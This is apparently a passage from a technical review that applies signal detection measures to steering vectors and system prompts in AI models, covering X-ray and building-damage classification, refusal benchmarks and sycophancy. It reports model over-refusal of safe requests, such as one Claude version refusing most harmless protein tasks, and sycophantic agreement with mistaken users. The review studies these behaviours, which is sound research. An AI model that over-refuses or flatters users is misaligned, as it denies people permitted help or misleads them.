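F1 is twice the number of hits, divided by the number of signal cases plus the number of positive responses. If b is the share of signal cases, then

F1 = 2bH / [b + bH + (1 − b)FA]

When signal cases are common, extra hits outweigh extra false alarms in this formula, so a model can raise its score a lot by answering yes more often. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved that a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by calling every case positive, which scores 2b/(1 + b). In the X-ray test b is .625, so a model that always answers yes scores .769.

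A model that can partly distinguish pneumonia from normal X-rays can gain even more F1 from a threshold shift. With a strict threshold, an equal-variance model with a d′ of 2.1 catches 41% of pneumonia cases and raises false alarms on 1% of normal X-rays, for an F1 of .58. With a lower threshold, it catches 92% and raises false alarms on 24%, for an F1 of .89. This gain is larger than any of the three directions gave MedGemma, though discrimination is unchanged.

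Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found that LLaVA-Med-7B said yes to all 2,513 questions it answered. They recommend swapping in another patient's X-ray, once with the same right answer and once with the opposite one, and checking whether the model's answer changes with the right answer. The score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate on the swapped pictures, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. MedGemma scored about 30 out of 100, so its answers depend on the picture.

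### A separate threshold for every condition

Farina and colleagues therefore chose a separate threshold for each condition, including the unsteered models. They set aside 200 training images, using 100 to select each vector's layer and strength and the other 100 to find the threshold that maximized each condition's F1. This procedure is called threshold calibration, but "calibration" here means setting the threshold, not matching a model's confidence to its accuracy. It amounts to giving each condition its own constant offset, like the one Bendre and colleagues added to every margin. The table shows the resulting F1 scores on the test set.

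| Model | Unsteered | Pneumonia text | Image-conditioned | Answer bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | .891 | .885 | .899 | .887 |
| CheXOne | .853 | .867 | .852 | .807 |
| NV-Reason | .769 | .862 | .873 | .798 |

MedGemma's gain disappeared with a new threshold, which alone raised its F1 from .576 to .891. None of the three vectors then changed F1 by more than .008. CheXOne's small gain from pneumonia text is well within the margin of error (95% interval −.046 to +.063).

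However, the search may have missed a real improvement in discrimination. Farina and colleagues selected layers and strengths by F1 before choosing any thresholds, which favours vectors that happen to move the threshold to a good place. Selecting by AUC would have targeted discrimination directly.

The threshold that maximizes F1 may also be a poor choice for a hospital. With image-conditioned steering, MedGemma detected 92% of pneumonia cases and raised false alarms on 22% of normal X-rays. At those rates, if one patient in twenty had pneumonia, about four in five alarms would be false. The model's discrimination might also be worse on other data. Lotfinia and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the share of noise cases answered correctly) at only 57% on a harder set of questions that require the image.

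### The gains that survived in NV-Reason

NV-Reason is the exception, because both disease directions beat the unsteered model once each had its own threshold. The 95% intervals for the gain were +.039 to +.119 for the pneumonia-text direction and +.063 to +.124 for the image-conditioned direction. The steered hit and false-alarm rates imply d′ values of 1.79 and 2.05.

The unsteered F1 of .769 equals that of a model that answers yes to every X-ray. The selected threshold therefore probably classified every X-ray, or nearly every one, as positive, which is the best policy for F1 when a model's score carries no information. Steering then seems to have turned a nearly useless score into a useful one, which a threshold shift cannot do. Farina and colleagues do not report the unsteered model's AUC, which would show how well its score separated positive from negative X-rays.

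The unsteered model may still be able to read X-rays, even though its score is useless. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained NV-Reason to write out its reasoning before it answers (*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*). It is therefore very unlikely to begin with Yes or No, the two words that the score compares. The disease directions raised the combined probability of these words to 5% and 25%. Farina and colleagues think that steering partly restored the expected answer format, and they accept that a different prompt might reduce the apparent benefit of steering.

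The answer-bias direction also casts doubt on whether the gain has to do with pneumonia. It left the combined probability of Yes and No at about 0.02%, and its F1 was only .798 because its threshold produced false alarms on 83% of normal X-rays. But its precision–recall area, which depends only on how the scores rank the X-rays, was .886, compared with .864 for the image-conditioned direction, .916 for pneumonia text and about .625 for guessing. A vector with no medical content thus ranked the X-rays about as well as one built from X-rays. A fairer comparison would let the unsteered model finish its reasoning and then score its answer.

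### What random vectors test

Farina and colleagues also replaced each steering vector with 20 random vectors of the same size, added at the same layer. At the fixed threshold, some of these raised F1 as much as the chosen directions. All three of CheXOne's steering results, and MedGemma's results for the answer-bias and image-conditioned directions, fell within or near the random range. A random vector can raise F1 because it usually changes the logits of Yes and No by different amounts. If the difference is similar for every picture, the vector works like a constant offset, and when the original threshold is badly placed, about half of such offsets will push in the helpful direction.

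*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), by contrast, found that random vectors had an average effect close to zero. It compared them with contrastive steering vectors of equal size at 109 settings, where the steering vectors increased the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124. This is compatible with the earlier result, because large random shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Researchers who use this control should report the whole range of random results as well as the mean.

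A steering direction can also beat random vectors without improving diagnosis. MedGemma's pneumonia-text direction clearly beat them at the fixed threshold, but when the steered and unsteered models each had their own threshold, the steered model's F1 was slightly lower. The comparison with random vectors tests whether the direction matters, and a direction can matter because it makes the model answer yes more often.

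### A fear direction for earthquake damage

Moving a threshold can be a sensible goal in itself, as in work on when a model should use a tool. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) started with a system that rarely called a building unsafe. The system uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. The model first writes a structured description of the damage from photographs. It then uses this description, similar past cases and inspection rules to rate the building Green (inspected), Yellow (restricted use) or Red (unsafe). Red is the positive response. The test set has 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others. The unsteered model rated only 10 buildings Red, all correctly.

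Fear tends to make people more cautious about risk, and Zhou tested whether activations associated with fear would make the model more likely to choose Red. Zhou started with photographs that people had labelled by emotion and removed those showing damaged buildings, disasters or war, because the vector might otherwise have encoded rubble rather than fear. The fear vector is the average activation for 211 frightening scenes minus the average for 211 neutral ones, at three late layers. Zhou fixed the vector's direction and strength before applying it to any images of buildings. The strength was half the average difference between the two kinds of scene, because higher strengths made the model much worse at recognising emotions.

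The table gives d′ and c as Zhou reports them, along with the counts they imply.

| Condition | Hits (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Published descriptions | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | +0.91 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | +2.17 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | +0.90 |
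| Output threshold lowered | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Adding the fear direction nearly tripled the hits and produced 10 false alarms, and subtracting it eliminated Red ratings. A happiness direction of the same relative strength raised the hit rate by only 3 percentage points, so not every emotional direction has this effect. A sadness direction made the model unusable at every strength Zhou tried, so the effect may still come from negative emotion in general. The random control used only one vector at this strength and five at double the strength, though none came close to the fear direction's effect.

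The second row of the table shows the results after Zhou replaced the model's own descriptions of the damage with those published in the dataset. Discrimination improved a great deal, but the model still missed 14 of the 37 unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms, so it was still biased against choosing Red. The fall in c from +1.35 to +0.91 does not show that this bias weakened, because stronger evidence from unsafe buildings also moves the midpoint from which c is measured, as in change B of the chatbot example.

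### Two routes to 38 Red ratings

A simpler way to get more Red ratings is to lower the probability of Red required for that rating. Zhou lowered this threshold until the unsteered model gave 38 Red ratings, as many as it gave when steered with the fear direction. The criterion was almost the same (−0.18 versus −0.16 with steering), but d′ was only 0.53, versus 1.03 with steering.

If the evidence for safe and unsafe buildings had equal spreads, lowering the threshold would have left d′ at 1.52. It changed d′ because the model's probabilities identify some obvious cases but carry little information about the rest. The 10 buildings with the highest probability of Red were all unsafe, but the next 28 were 15 unsafe buildings and 13 others, about the same mix as picking 28 at random from the remaining 55. These counts would fit a distribution for unsafe buildings about twice as wide as the one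 for the other buildings.

Steering can do better than lowering the output threshold because it doesn't have to add the same amount to every building's score. When Zhou steered only the first stage, in which the model describes the photographs, the hit rate rose by 46 points, or 94% of the full effect. Steering only the second stage, with the descriptions held fixed, raised it by 3 points. The fear direction therefore worked mainly by changing the descriptions, which can change the buildings' ranking. Compared with the unsteered model, steering added 18 hits and 10 false alarms, while lowering the output threshold added 15 hits and 13 false alarms.

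Zhou concludes that steering moved the criterion without improving discrimination, because d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03. This conflicts with the comparison at 38 Red ratings, where steering did better than the model's own scores. That comparison is fairer because the unsteered model's d′ depends so heavily on the threshold. By that comparison, steering may have improved discrimination among the less obvious cases.

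### What 65 buildings can show

The model clearly became more ready to call buildings unsafe, as its hit rate rose by 49 points (95% interval 31 to 67). That change is worthwhile if missing 18 unsafe buildings would do more harm than closing 10 others unnecessarily.

The changes in d′ are much less certain. The unsteered model had no false alarms, so its d′ is finite only because of the log-linear correction. A single false alarm would have made the corrected value 1.03, the same as after steering, so the entire reported loss of discrimination depends on one building. The same problem affects the random vector, where two extra hits and two false alarms produce a loss of 0.60. When the fear direction was subtracted, the model gave no Red ratings, so the d′ of −0.11 reflects only the correction and the unequal numbers of safe and unsafe buildings.

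Steering produced only three more hits and three fewer false alarms than the output threshold. If the two sets of ratings were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ would run from about −0.4 to +1.4. A paired analysis might narrow this, but a convincing answer needs several hundred buildings.

### Beating the threshold curve

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) reports a larger and stricter test of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 355 construction scenes edited so that a worker stood either within an excavator's operating zone or well clear of it. The model called 85% of the dangerous scenes hazardous, but also 74% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of 0.37 and a c of −0.83. It therefore reported this hazard far too often, although it had rated buildings Red too rarely. A vector that made it more likely to report danger in general would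 probably improve its building ratings but make its judgments of the construction scenes worse.

Zhou compared each intervention's false-alarm rate with the rate the unsteered model would have at the same hit rate if only its threshold were changed. Steering the model on every image gave roughly the same false-alarm rate as changing the threshold. Zhou then steered the model only on images for which a probe on its activations indicated that the worker was far away. This gave a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 43%, while a threshold change with the same hit rate gave 65% false alarms. d′ was 0.94 with the selective steering and 0.38 with the threshold change.

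The improvement came from the probe, which detected information about distance that the model's answers mostly didn't use. The probe needed labelled examples, and on its own it separated the scenes better than the steered model did. It learned from edited pictures with a single pasted worker. Its AUC was .52 on ordinary photographs of construction sites, so the method would need new training data to work there.

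## System prompts and refusals of unsafe requests

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which most developers don't have. They mainly change a model's behaviour by writing a system prompt, often one that tells the model to put safety first. Such a prompt usually makes the model refuse more unsafe requests. It can also cause over-refusal, which is refusing safe requests because they resemble unsafe ones. Refusing is the positive response here, so an over-refusal is a false alarm.

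### Safe requests with unsafe twins

A test can miss over-refusal if its safe requests look nothing like its unsafe ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by changing as few words as possible, such as how to kill a person. A model that refuses every question containing "kill" wrongly refuses the safe version, and a model that answers everything wrongly answers the unsafe one, so a model must use the rest of the question to get both right.

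Röttger and colleagues tested two open models with and without a system prompt that emphasises safety, and classified every response by hand. The last two columns are calculated from their counts of full refusals, with the log-linear correction.

| Model | System prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | None | .975 | .14 | 3.00 | −0.42 |
| Llama 2 70B | Safety | .995 | .38 | 2.74 | −1.07 |
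| Mistral 7B | None | .235 | .008 | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| Mistral 7B | Safety | .875 | .096 | 2.44 | 0.08 |

Both prompts lowered the criterion a lot. Llama 2 already refused nearly every unsafe question, so its prompt mostly added refusals of safe questions, and the drop in d′ is within sampling error. Mistral's prompt also raised d′ by 0.83. A threshold change alone could explain Mistral's rates only if the spread of the evidence for unsafe questions were little more than half the spread for safe ones. So a system prompt can apparently improve discrimination, but two prompts are too few to show whether this is usual.

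### Seventy-two system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth compared 72 system prompts from eight families, each with its own priority:

- **Answer:** help directly when it is safe.
- **Refuse:** decline harmful requests.
- **Clarify:** ask a question when the user's intent is unclear.
- **Evidence:** answer only with enough information.
- **Safe Help:** offer a safe alternative to a harmful request.
- **Transform:** treat harmful text as material to analyse.
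- **Hierarchy:** follow higher-ranking instructions over lower ones.
- **Source Isolation:** ignore instructions inside quoted text.

Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each. One vague Refuse prompt is "Be safety-first when responding." The explicit prompts describe what to refuse, and the most detailed ones, called explicit with fallback, add instructions for doubtful cases.

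The requests stayed the same while the system prompts changed. All 250 safe requests and 200 of the 600 unsafe ones came from XSTest. The other 400 came from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well models resist misuse. Ten open models received all 850 requests, and three commercial models received a small sample of them.

All 13 models refused more readily with Refuse prompts, where the criterion c averaged .302, than with Answer prompts, where it averaged .553. At the overall average d′ of about 2.37, lowering c from .553 to .302 would raise the refusal rate from 74% to 81% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones.

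Greater clarity also lowered the criterion, while d′ barely moved:

| Clarity | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | .506 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | .435 | 2.35 |
| Explicit with fallback | .363 | 2.41 |

Models may have refused more, which lowers the criterion, because the detailed prompts mention refusal more often rather than because they are clearer. Of the 24 most detailed prompts, 15 mention refusing or declining, including two of the three Answer prompts, while none of the 24 vague prompts does. Still, the detailed prompts did not reduce d′, whereas instructions to be conservative have lowered sensitivity on factual questions.

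d′ varied far more across models than across prompts. Model averages ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a developer who wants better discrimination would probably gain more from changing the model than from rewriting the prompt.

### What partial η² measures

Gupta and Tanwisuth conclude that system prompts mainly shift the criterion. Their main evidence is a statistic called partial η², which was .286 for the effect of prompt family on c and .080 for its effect on d′. They calculated d′ and c for each of the 312 combinations of model, family and clarity, and then divided up the variation:

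partial η² = SS(effect) / [SS(effect) + SS(error)]

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. SS(effect) is the variation that family accounts for, and SS(error) is the variation left after accounting for model, family and clarity. A value of .286 therefore means family explains 28.6% of the variation in c that model and clarity do not. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains that partial η² describes the sample and slightly overstates the effect in the population. The correction it gives lowers the two values to about .26 and .06.

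Partial η² is lower for d′ (.080) than for c (.286) largely because d′ is noisier. The prompts moved the two measures by similar amounts: Answer and Refuse prompts differed by 0.25 in c, and Answer and Evidence prompts differed by 0.21 in d′ (2.46 against 2.25). d′ is the difference between two z-scores, while c is half their sum, so if the two rates vary independently, d′ has twice the standard deviation of c. Under that assumption, if the prompt families had moved both measures equally, a partial η² of .286 for c would correspond to about .09 for d′, close to the reported .080.

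A criterion shift has a larger effect on what users see, because it moves both z-scores by its full size, while an equal change in d′ moves each by half as much on average. The evidence on clarity is also stronger, because clarity moved c by .143 and d′ by no more than .06.

The error term also contains any effect that differs between models. If a prompt raised d′ by 0.5 in half of the models and lowered it by 0.5 in the rest, its average effect would be zero and partial η² would not reflect these changes. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that the direction of the d′ differences varied from model to model. Their results are good evidence that no family reliably improves discrimination, but a particular prompt may still improve it in a particular model, as Mistral's seems to have done.

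### Questions and safe help count as misses

Gupta and Tanwisuth count only outright refusals, so they score a clarifying question or a safe alternative in response to an unsafe request as a miss, the same as full instructions.

Scoring a clarifying question as a non-refusal can lower d′ even when a prompt replaces the same share of refusals for safe and unsafe requests. Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones, and a new prompt replaces a fifth of the refusals in each group with questions. The refusal rates fall to 64% and 4%, d′ falls from 2.49 to 2.11, and c rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Clarify and Evidence prompts both had a significantly lower d′ than Answer prompts, and both families include many instructions to ask questions. Across all the study's test sets, Clarify prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. Some of the small effect on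 d′ may therefore come from how these questions were scored.

Safe partial help causes a similar problem, and newer models are more likely to offer it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as far as it safely can, rewarding responses for safety and usefulness. Human and automated raters preferred the resulting responses to those of models trained to refuse, but this scoring would penalise them. The penalty is larger on HarmBench, where 100 of the 400 text requests ask for copyrighted material. A model that offers a summary of the book instead, and refuses everything else, has a hit rate of only 83%. With 5% false alarms, its d′ is 2.6.

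### A small model as judge

Llama-3.1-8B, which was also one of the 13 models tested, classified the responses. It received only the response, with no information about which prompt the tested model had received or whether the request was unsafe. It judged each response three times under different instructions, and the three labels agreed for 75% of responses. Gupta and Tanwisuth also had one person label 105 responses from the commercial models. The final automated label matched the person's for 72 of them, including 18 of the 21 that the person called refusals. But the classifier labelled as refusals six of the 27 responses that the person called safe help.

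Random errors of this sort mostly reduce d′. Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones, and the judge misses 10% of the refusals and mistakes 3% of the other responses for refusals. The measured d′ is then 2.12 instead of 2.59, while c hardly changes. A noisy judge can therefore obscure an improvement in discrimination more than a shift in the criterion.

Errors that depend on the style of the response are worse, since a system prompt changes the style. Röttger and colleagues also classified their responses automatically, once by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and once with GPT-4. The resulting d′ values for Mistral are:

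| Judge | Without safety prompt | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.61 | 2.44 |
| Phrase search | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4 | 2.25 | 1.77 |

The same prompt reduced discrimination when the same responses were scored with GPT-4's labels. This is mainly because GPT-4 labeled no responses to safe questions as refusals without the prompt, while people labeled two. With so few of these false alarms, two responses can change d′ by about half a standard deviation.

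*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same two measures but makes different choices. Its judge is a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, and indirect refusals count as refusals. It also includes a check that doesn't rely on signal detection theory. For the harmful requests alone, and then for the harmless ones, the check compares a, the number of requests that the model refuses only with the image, with b, the number it refuses only without it:

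log[(a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5)]

A positive value for both sets means the model refuses more requests in each. A similar check on system prompts would show whether they change refusal rates for safe and unsafe requests in the same direction, and it would not require assuming normal distributions.

### Implied curves and eight unsafe requests

Gupta and Tanwisuth averaged each language model's d′ over the prompt families and drew the ROC curve that an equal-variance signal detection model predicts for that average. They did not measure the curves by moving a threshold. The AUCs, from .756 to .998, come from the same calculation, so they add no evidence about discrimination.

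If the spreads are unequal, d′ also changes with the threshold. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, found in simulated memory experiments that a measure called d_a largely avoids this problem:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

Here s is the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation, and d_a equals d′ when s is 1. In human memory s is about 0.8, but nobody has shown that refusals have the same value. The unsafe requests could well be more varied than the safe ones, since they range from violent crime to song lyrics.

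If s is 0.8, the difference in criterion between the Answer and Refuse prompts would by itself change d′ by only about 0.06. If s is 0.5, roughly what Zhou's building ratings suggested, it would change d′ by 0.17. With s at 0.5, the lower criterion under the most detailed prompts should have reduced d′ by about 0.10, so discrimination could have improved by that much or slightly more even though the measured d′ stayed nearly constant.

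The results for the three commercial models (GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) are much less certain, because these models received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all the models are unsafe. If a model refuses all eight under every prompt in a family and then starts answering one of them, d′ falls by about 1.3, which is more than the 1.20 gap between Gemini (4.08) and Claude (2.88). Adding more prompts does not fix this, because the number of unsafe requests stays the same.

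Gupta and Tanwisuth also excluded empty responses that a company's own filter had blocked. If a filter blocks the most obviously dangerous requests, excluding these responses removes likely hits and makes the product seem worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.

To check whether the unequal samples had produced their main result, they repeated the analysis on two matched sets. The table gives partial η².

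| Models and requests | Family, d′ | Family, c | Clarity, d′ | Clarity, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | .080 | .286 | .014 | .188 |
| Ten open models, same 850 requests | .063 | .360 | .002 | .260 |
| All 13 models, same 28 requests | .060 | .215 | .013 | .098 |

The pattern holds, so it does not depend on the commercial models having seen fewer requests. The ten open models provide the best evidence. If the families had moved d′ and c equally, a partial η² of .360 for c would correspond to about .12 for d′, after allowing for the extra noise. The reported value is half that. But all three analyses use the same judge, definition of refusal and equal-variance formula, so the check cannot detect errors in these.

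### One model, several values of d′

The absolute values of d′ did change with the set of requests, as they should. The safe questions in XSTest use similar vocabulary to the unsafe ones, but some kinds are much harder to tell apart from unsafe questions than others. With its safety prompt, Llama 2 refused 24 of 25 questions made safe by their context, such as how to build a weapon in a video game, but only 3 of 25 questions about public information, such as the Queen's date of birth. Measured against the same 200 unsafe questions, its d′ is 0.86 for the first group and 3.54 for the second.

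Two-thirds of the unsafe requests in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study come from HarmBench, which does not include similarly worded safe requests. A model could therefore separate many of these unsafe requests from XSTest's short safe questions by topic or style.

XSTest's safe questions are also much easier for current models than they were for Llama 2. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of these questions, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer over-refusal test. For a model that refuses 95% of unsafe requests, d′ is 3.97 with 1% false alarms and 2.17 with 30%. When false alarms are very rare, a few refusals can also change a comparison between prompts. If a prompt raises false alarms from 1% to 2%, or by two or three of XSTest's 250 safe questions, d′ drops by 0.27,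 which is more than the difference between Answer and Evidence prompts.

The choice of unsafe requests matters just as much. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the protein's risk: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. They also wrote 15 separate requests with an explicitly harmful purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% of the harmless tasks, 17% of the highest-risk ones and 96% of the explicitly harmful requests. Its d′ is 0.80 if the highest-risk tasks are the signal cases and 3.43 if the explicitly harmful requests are. The highest-risk tasks are framed as legitimate research, so it is debatable whether a model should refuse them.

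Weidener and colleagues measured discrimination as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored .234 on this measure, far below Opus 4.6's .667, because it refused 77% of the harmless tasks instead of 33%. But both versions refused every highest-risk task, so the hit rate had no room to rise. A lower threshold for refusing would produce this result without any loss of discrimination.

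They also tried four other system prompts on five models. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. Most of the Claude refusals came from a filter in Anthropic's service, which may explain why the system prompt made so little difference.

### Refusing harm and recognising it

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. A d′ computed from refusals depends on both how well the model recognises harm and how readily it refuses when it does, so a prompt could raise this d′ without improving recognition. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked inside eight open models for the difference between recognising harm and refusing. They generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, paired by verb, such as how to dispose of evidence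 and how to dispose of recycling, and recorded each model's activations at the end of the question.

A simple classifier could largely separate harmful from harmless questions without any safety prompt, and adding a safety prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. Instead, the prompts moved the activations for both kinds of question in similar directions, towards refusal.

The models' behaviour nonetheless changed in ways that look like better discrimination when measured by d′. Llama 2's official safety prompt cut Orca 2's compliance with harmful questions from 54% to 2% and raised its refusals of harmless questions from 0% to 4%. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 2.5 to 3.7. The prompt may have led the model to use a distinction it could already make. This may also explain Mistral's gain on XSTest, because its developers had deliberately released it without moderation.

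The evidence about recognition is limited. Zheng and colleagues judged the separation between harmful and harmless questions mainly from two-dimensional plots of the activations. They had also removed harmless questions that seemed ambiguous, so the remaining questions were easy to tell apart and a safety prompt had little room to improve recognition. A better test would use harder pairs of questions and compare a probe's AUC with and without the prompt.

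Zheng and colleagues also trained a safety prompt made of numerical vectors instead of words. The training objective pushes the model's activations towards refusal for harmful questions and away from it for harmless ones. Training that started from Llama 2's official prompt reduced compliance with another set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%. The drop alone could reflect a lower threshold for refusing, but the method is designed to improve discrimination, unlike a general instruction to be safe.

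## Steering against sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user whether or not the user is right. Researchers usually test for it with mistaken users, who state a false belief or object to a correct answer, and count how often the model gives in. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through the stages of training, likewise focuses on answers that change from right to wrong. A model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score on such a test. Like a refusal test with only unsafe requests, it can't show whether a model judges claims better or just agrees less.

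In signal-detection terms, agreeing with a correct user is a hit, and agreeing with a mistaken one is a false alarm. A sycophantic model has a low criterion for agreeing. A model that doesn't know the facts will also agree with many mistaken users, but its problem is a low d′, and making it more argumentative won't help.

### Stated beliefs and prompts against sycophancy

In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models 12,165 yes/no questions from Chinese web searches. They asked each question with no stated user belief, with a correct belief and with an incorrect one. They then repeated the two versions that stated a belief, adding an instruction not to accommodate the user's view unless it was true. The models could answer Yes, No or Uncertain.

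With reasoning switched on, Qwen agreed with 71.0% of correct users and 41.4% of mistaken ones. The instruction lowered these rates to 64.4% and 33.5%. The calculation is:

- Before: z(.710) = 0.55 and z(.414) = −0.22, so d′ = 0.77 and c = −0.17.
- After: z(.644) = 0.37 and z(.335) = −0.43, so d′ = 0.80 and c = 0.03.

Qwen's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 63.3% with mistaken users but fell from 71.0% to 64.4% with correct users, so the average over both groups rose by only 0.3 points. A test with only mistaken users would have made this look like a success.

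The table gives the same calculation for every model. In the columns with no stated belief, a hit or false alarm means the model's answer happened to match the belief the user would have stated.

| Model | Reasoning | d′: no belief | d′: belief | d′: belief and instruction | c: no belief | c: belief | c: belief and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Off | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
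| Qwen | On | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.13 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek | Off | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | On | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Doubao | Off | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Doubao | On | 1.13 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

Stating a belief lowered the criterion by 0.15 to 0.30 in five of the six settings, while d′ fell by 0.15 at most. Sycophancy on these questions is therefore mainly a response bias. The instruction raised the criterion in all six settings, but its effect on d′ varied. Discrimination worsened for Doubao with reasoning, because it agreed less often with correct users but no less often with mistaken ones. Discrimination seems to have improved for DeepSeek and Doubao without reasoning, though unequal spreads could explain some of this. Both models also answered Uncertain much more often, and Doubao did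 so for half of the mistaken users.

Some prompts against sycophancy make models less accurate. In *Beacon* (2026), Pandey, Puniya and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two replies to a user, one well reasoned and one flattering. They then gave each model an instruction aimed at its most common errors. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 61.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 88.0% to 78.7%. Three models mostly failed to answer in the required format. Of the other nine, six got worse, two stayed the same and one improved slightly. The test had only 75 items, so most of these changes are small, but Gemma lost 24 correct answers. Excessive disagreement can't explain the lost accuracy, because the flattering reply was always the wrong choice.

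### Asking about both sides of a topic

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether steering does any better. The study covers 25 topics, with two contradictory statements on each. Six topics concern well-established facts, with pairs such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". Another six pair a common misconception with its correction, and the rest are matters of opinion, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. The prompt told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, presented one statement as the user's view, and asked for a YES or NO. Buchan ran each statement 20 times, with some randomness in the model's output.

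Asking about both sides helps to identify sycophancy even where there is no right answer. Without steering, the model agreed every time that cats make better pets, and 95% of the time that dogs do. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but only 16% of the time with the opposite, so it was less sycophantic on that topic than the 90% alone would suggest. Seven topics met Buchan's standard for sycophancy, which was more than 60% agreement with each side.

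Buchan computed the steering vector at layer 8, just before the model answered, by subtracting the average activation for answers that agreed from the average for answers that disagreed, so adding the vector pushes the model towards disagreement. Buchan left some topics out of this calculation to use for testing. At twice the vector's natural size, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 9%, and agreement with established facts also fell, from 89% to 72%.

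### Why the result is hard to classify

The established facts have a right answer, so they allow a calculation of d′ and c. Without steering, the model agreed with the true statements in about 105 of 118 usable answers and with the false ones in about 1 of 118. After steering, it agreed with the true statements 72% of the time, and Buchan reports no change for the false ones. With the log-linear correction:

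- Before: z(.887) = 1.21 and z(.013) = −2.24, so d′ = 3.45 and c = 0.51.
- After: z(.718) = 0.58 and z(.013) = −2.24, so d′ = 2.82 and c = 0.83.

The criterion clearly rose, but the loss of 0.63 in d′ depends on a single false alarm. If that answer had been different, d′ after steering would be 3.21. A pure criterion shift would produce about 0.25 false alarms in 118 answers on average, so observing either one or none would be consistent with it. A real gain in discrimination would have been just as hard to detect, because the model already agreed with very few false statements.

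Buchan concludes that the vector captures agreement in general, but that its effect depends on the content. The main evidence is that the model's agreement with sycophantic opinions fell by 89% and its agreement with most of the true facts fell by 14%, although the two rates started out similar, at 93% and 96%. (These facts exclude the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model accepted only 55% of the time.) A random vector produced a much smaller difference between the two groups.

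This comparison is weaker than it looks, because rates near 100% can hide large differences in the underlying evidence. A logit margin of 2.9 gives 95% agreement and a margin of 6.9 gives 99.9%, which are hard to tell apart in 20 trials. Subtracting 5 from both margins lowers agreement to 11% and 87%. A pure criterion shift could therefore produce a gap like Buchan's.

The results for common misconceptions rule this out more convincingly. Before steering, the model agreed with their true versions only 48% of the time on average, and no more than 80% of the time for any one statement. An offset of 5 would have cut each rate to below 3%, but the average after steering was still above 25%. Steering therefore shifted the model's answers much more on some statements than on others.

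If agreement with a true fact counts as a hit and agreement with a sycophantic opinion as a false alarm, such uneven movement could be an improvement, since d′ rises from about −0.3 to 1.9. But this d′ measures how well the model separates facts from opinions, not how well it tells correct users from mistaken ones. The scoring also treats agreement with an opinion, such as that cats make better pets, as a false alarm, though such agreement is not an error in itself.

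### Casual, neutral and expert wording

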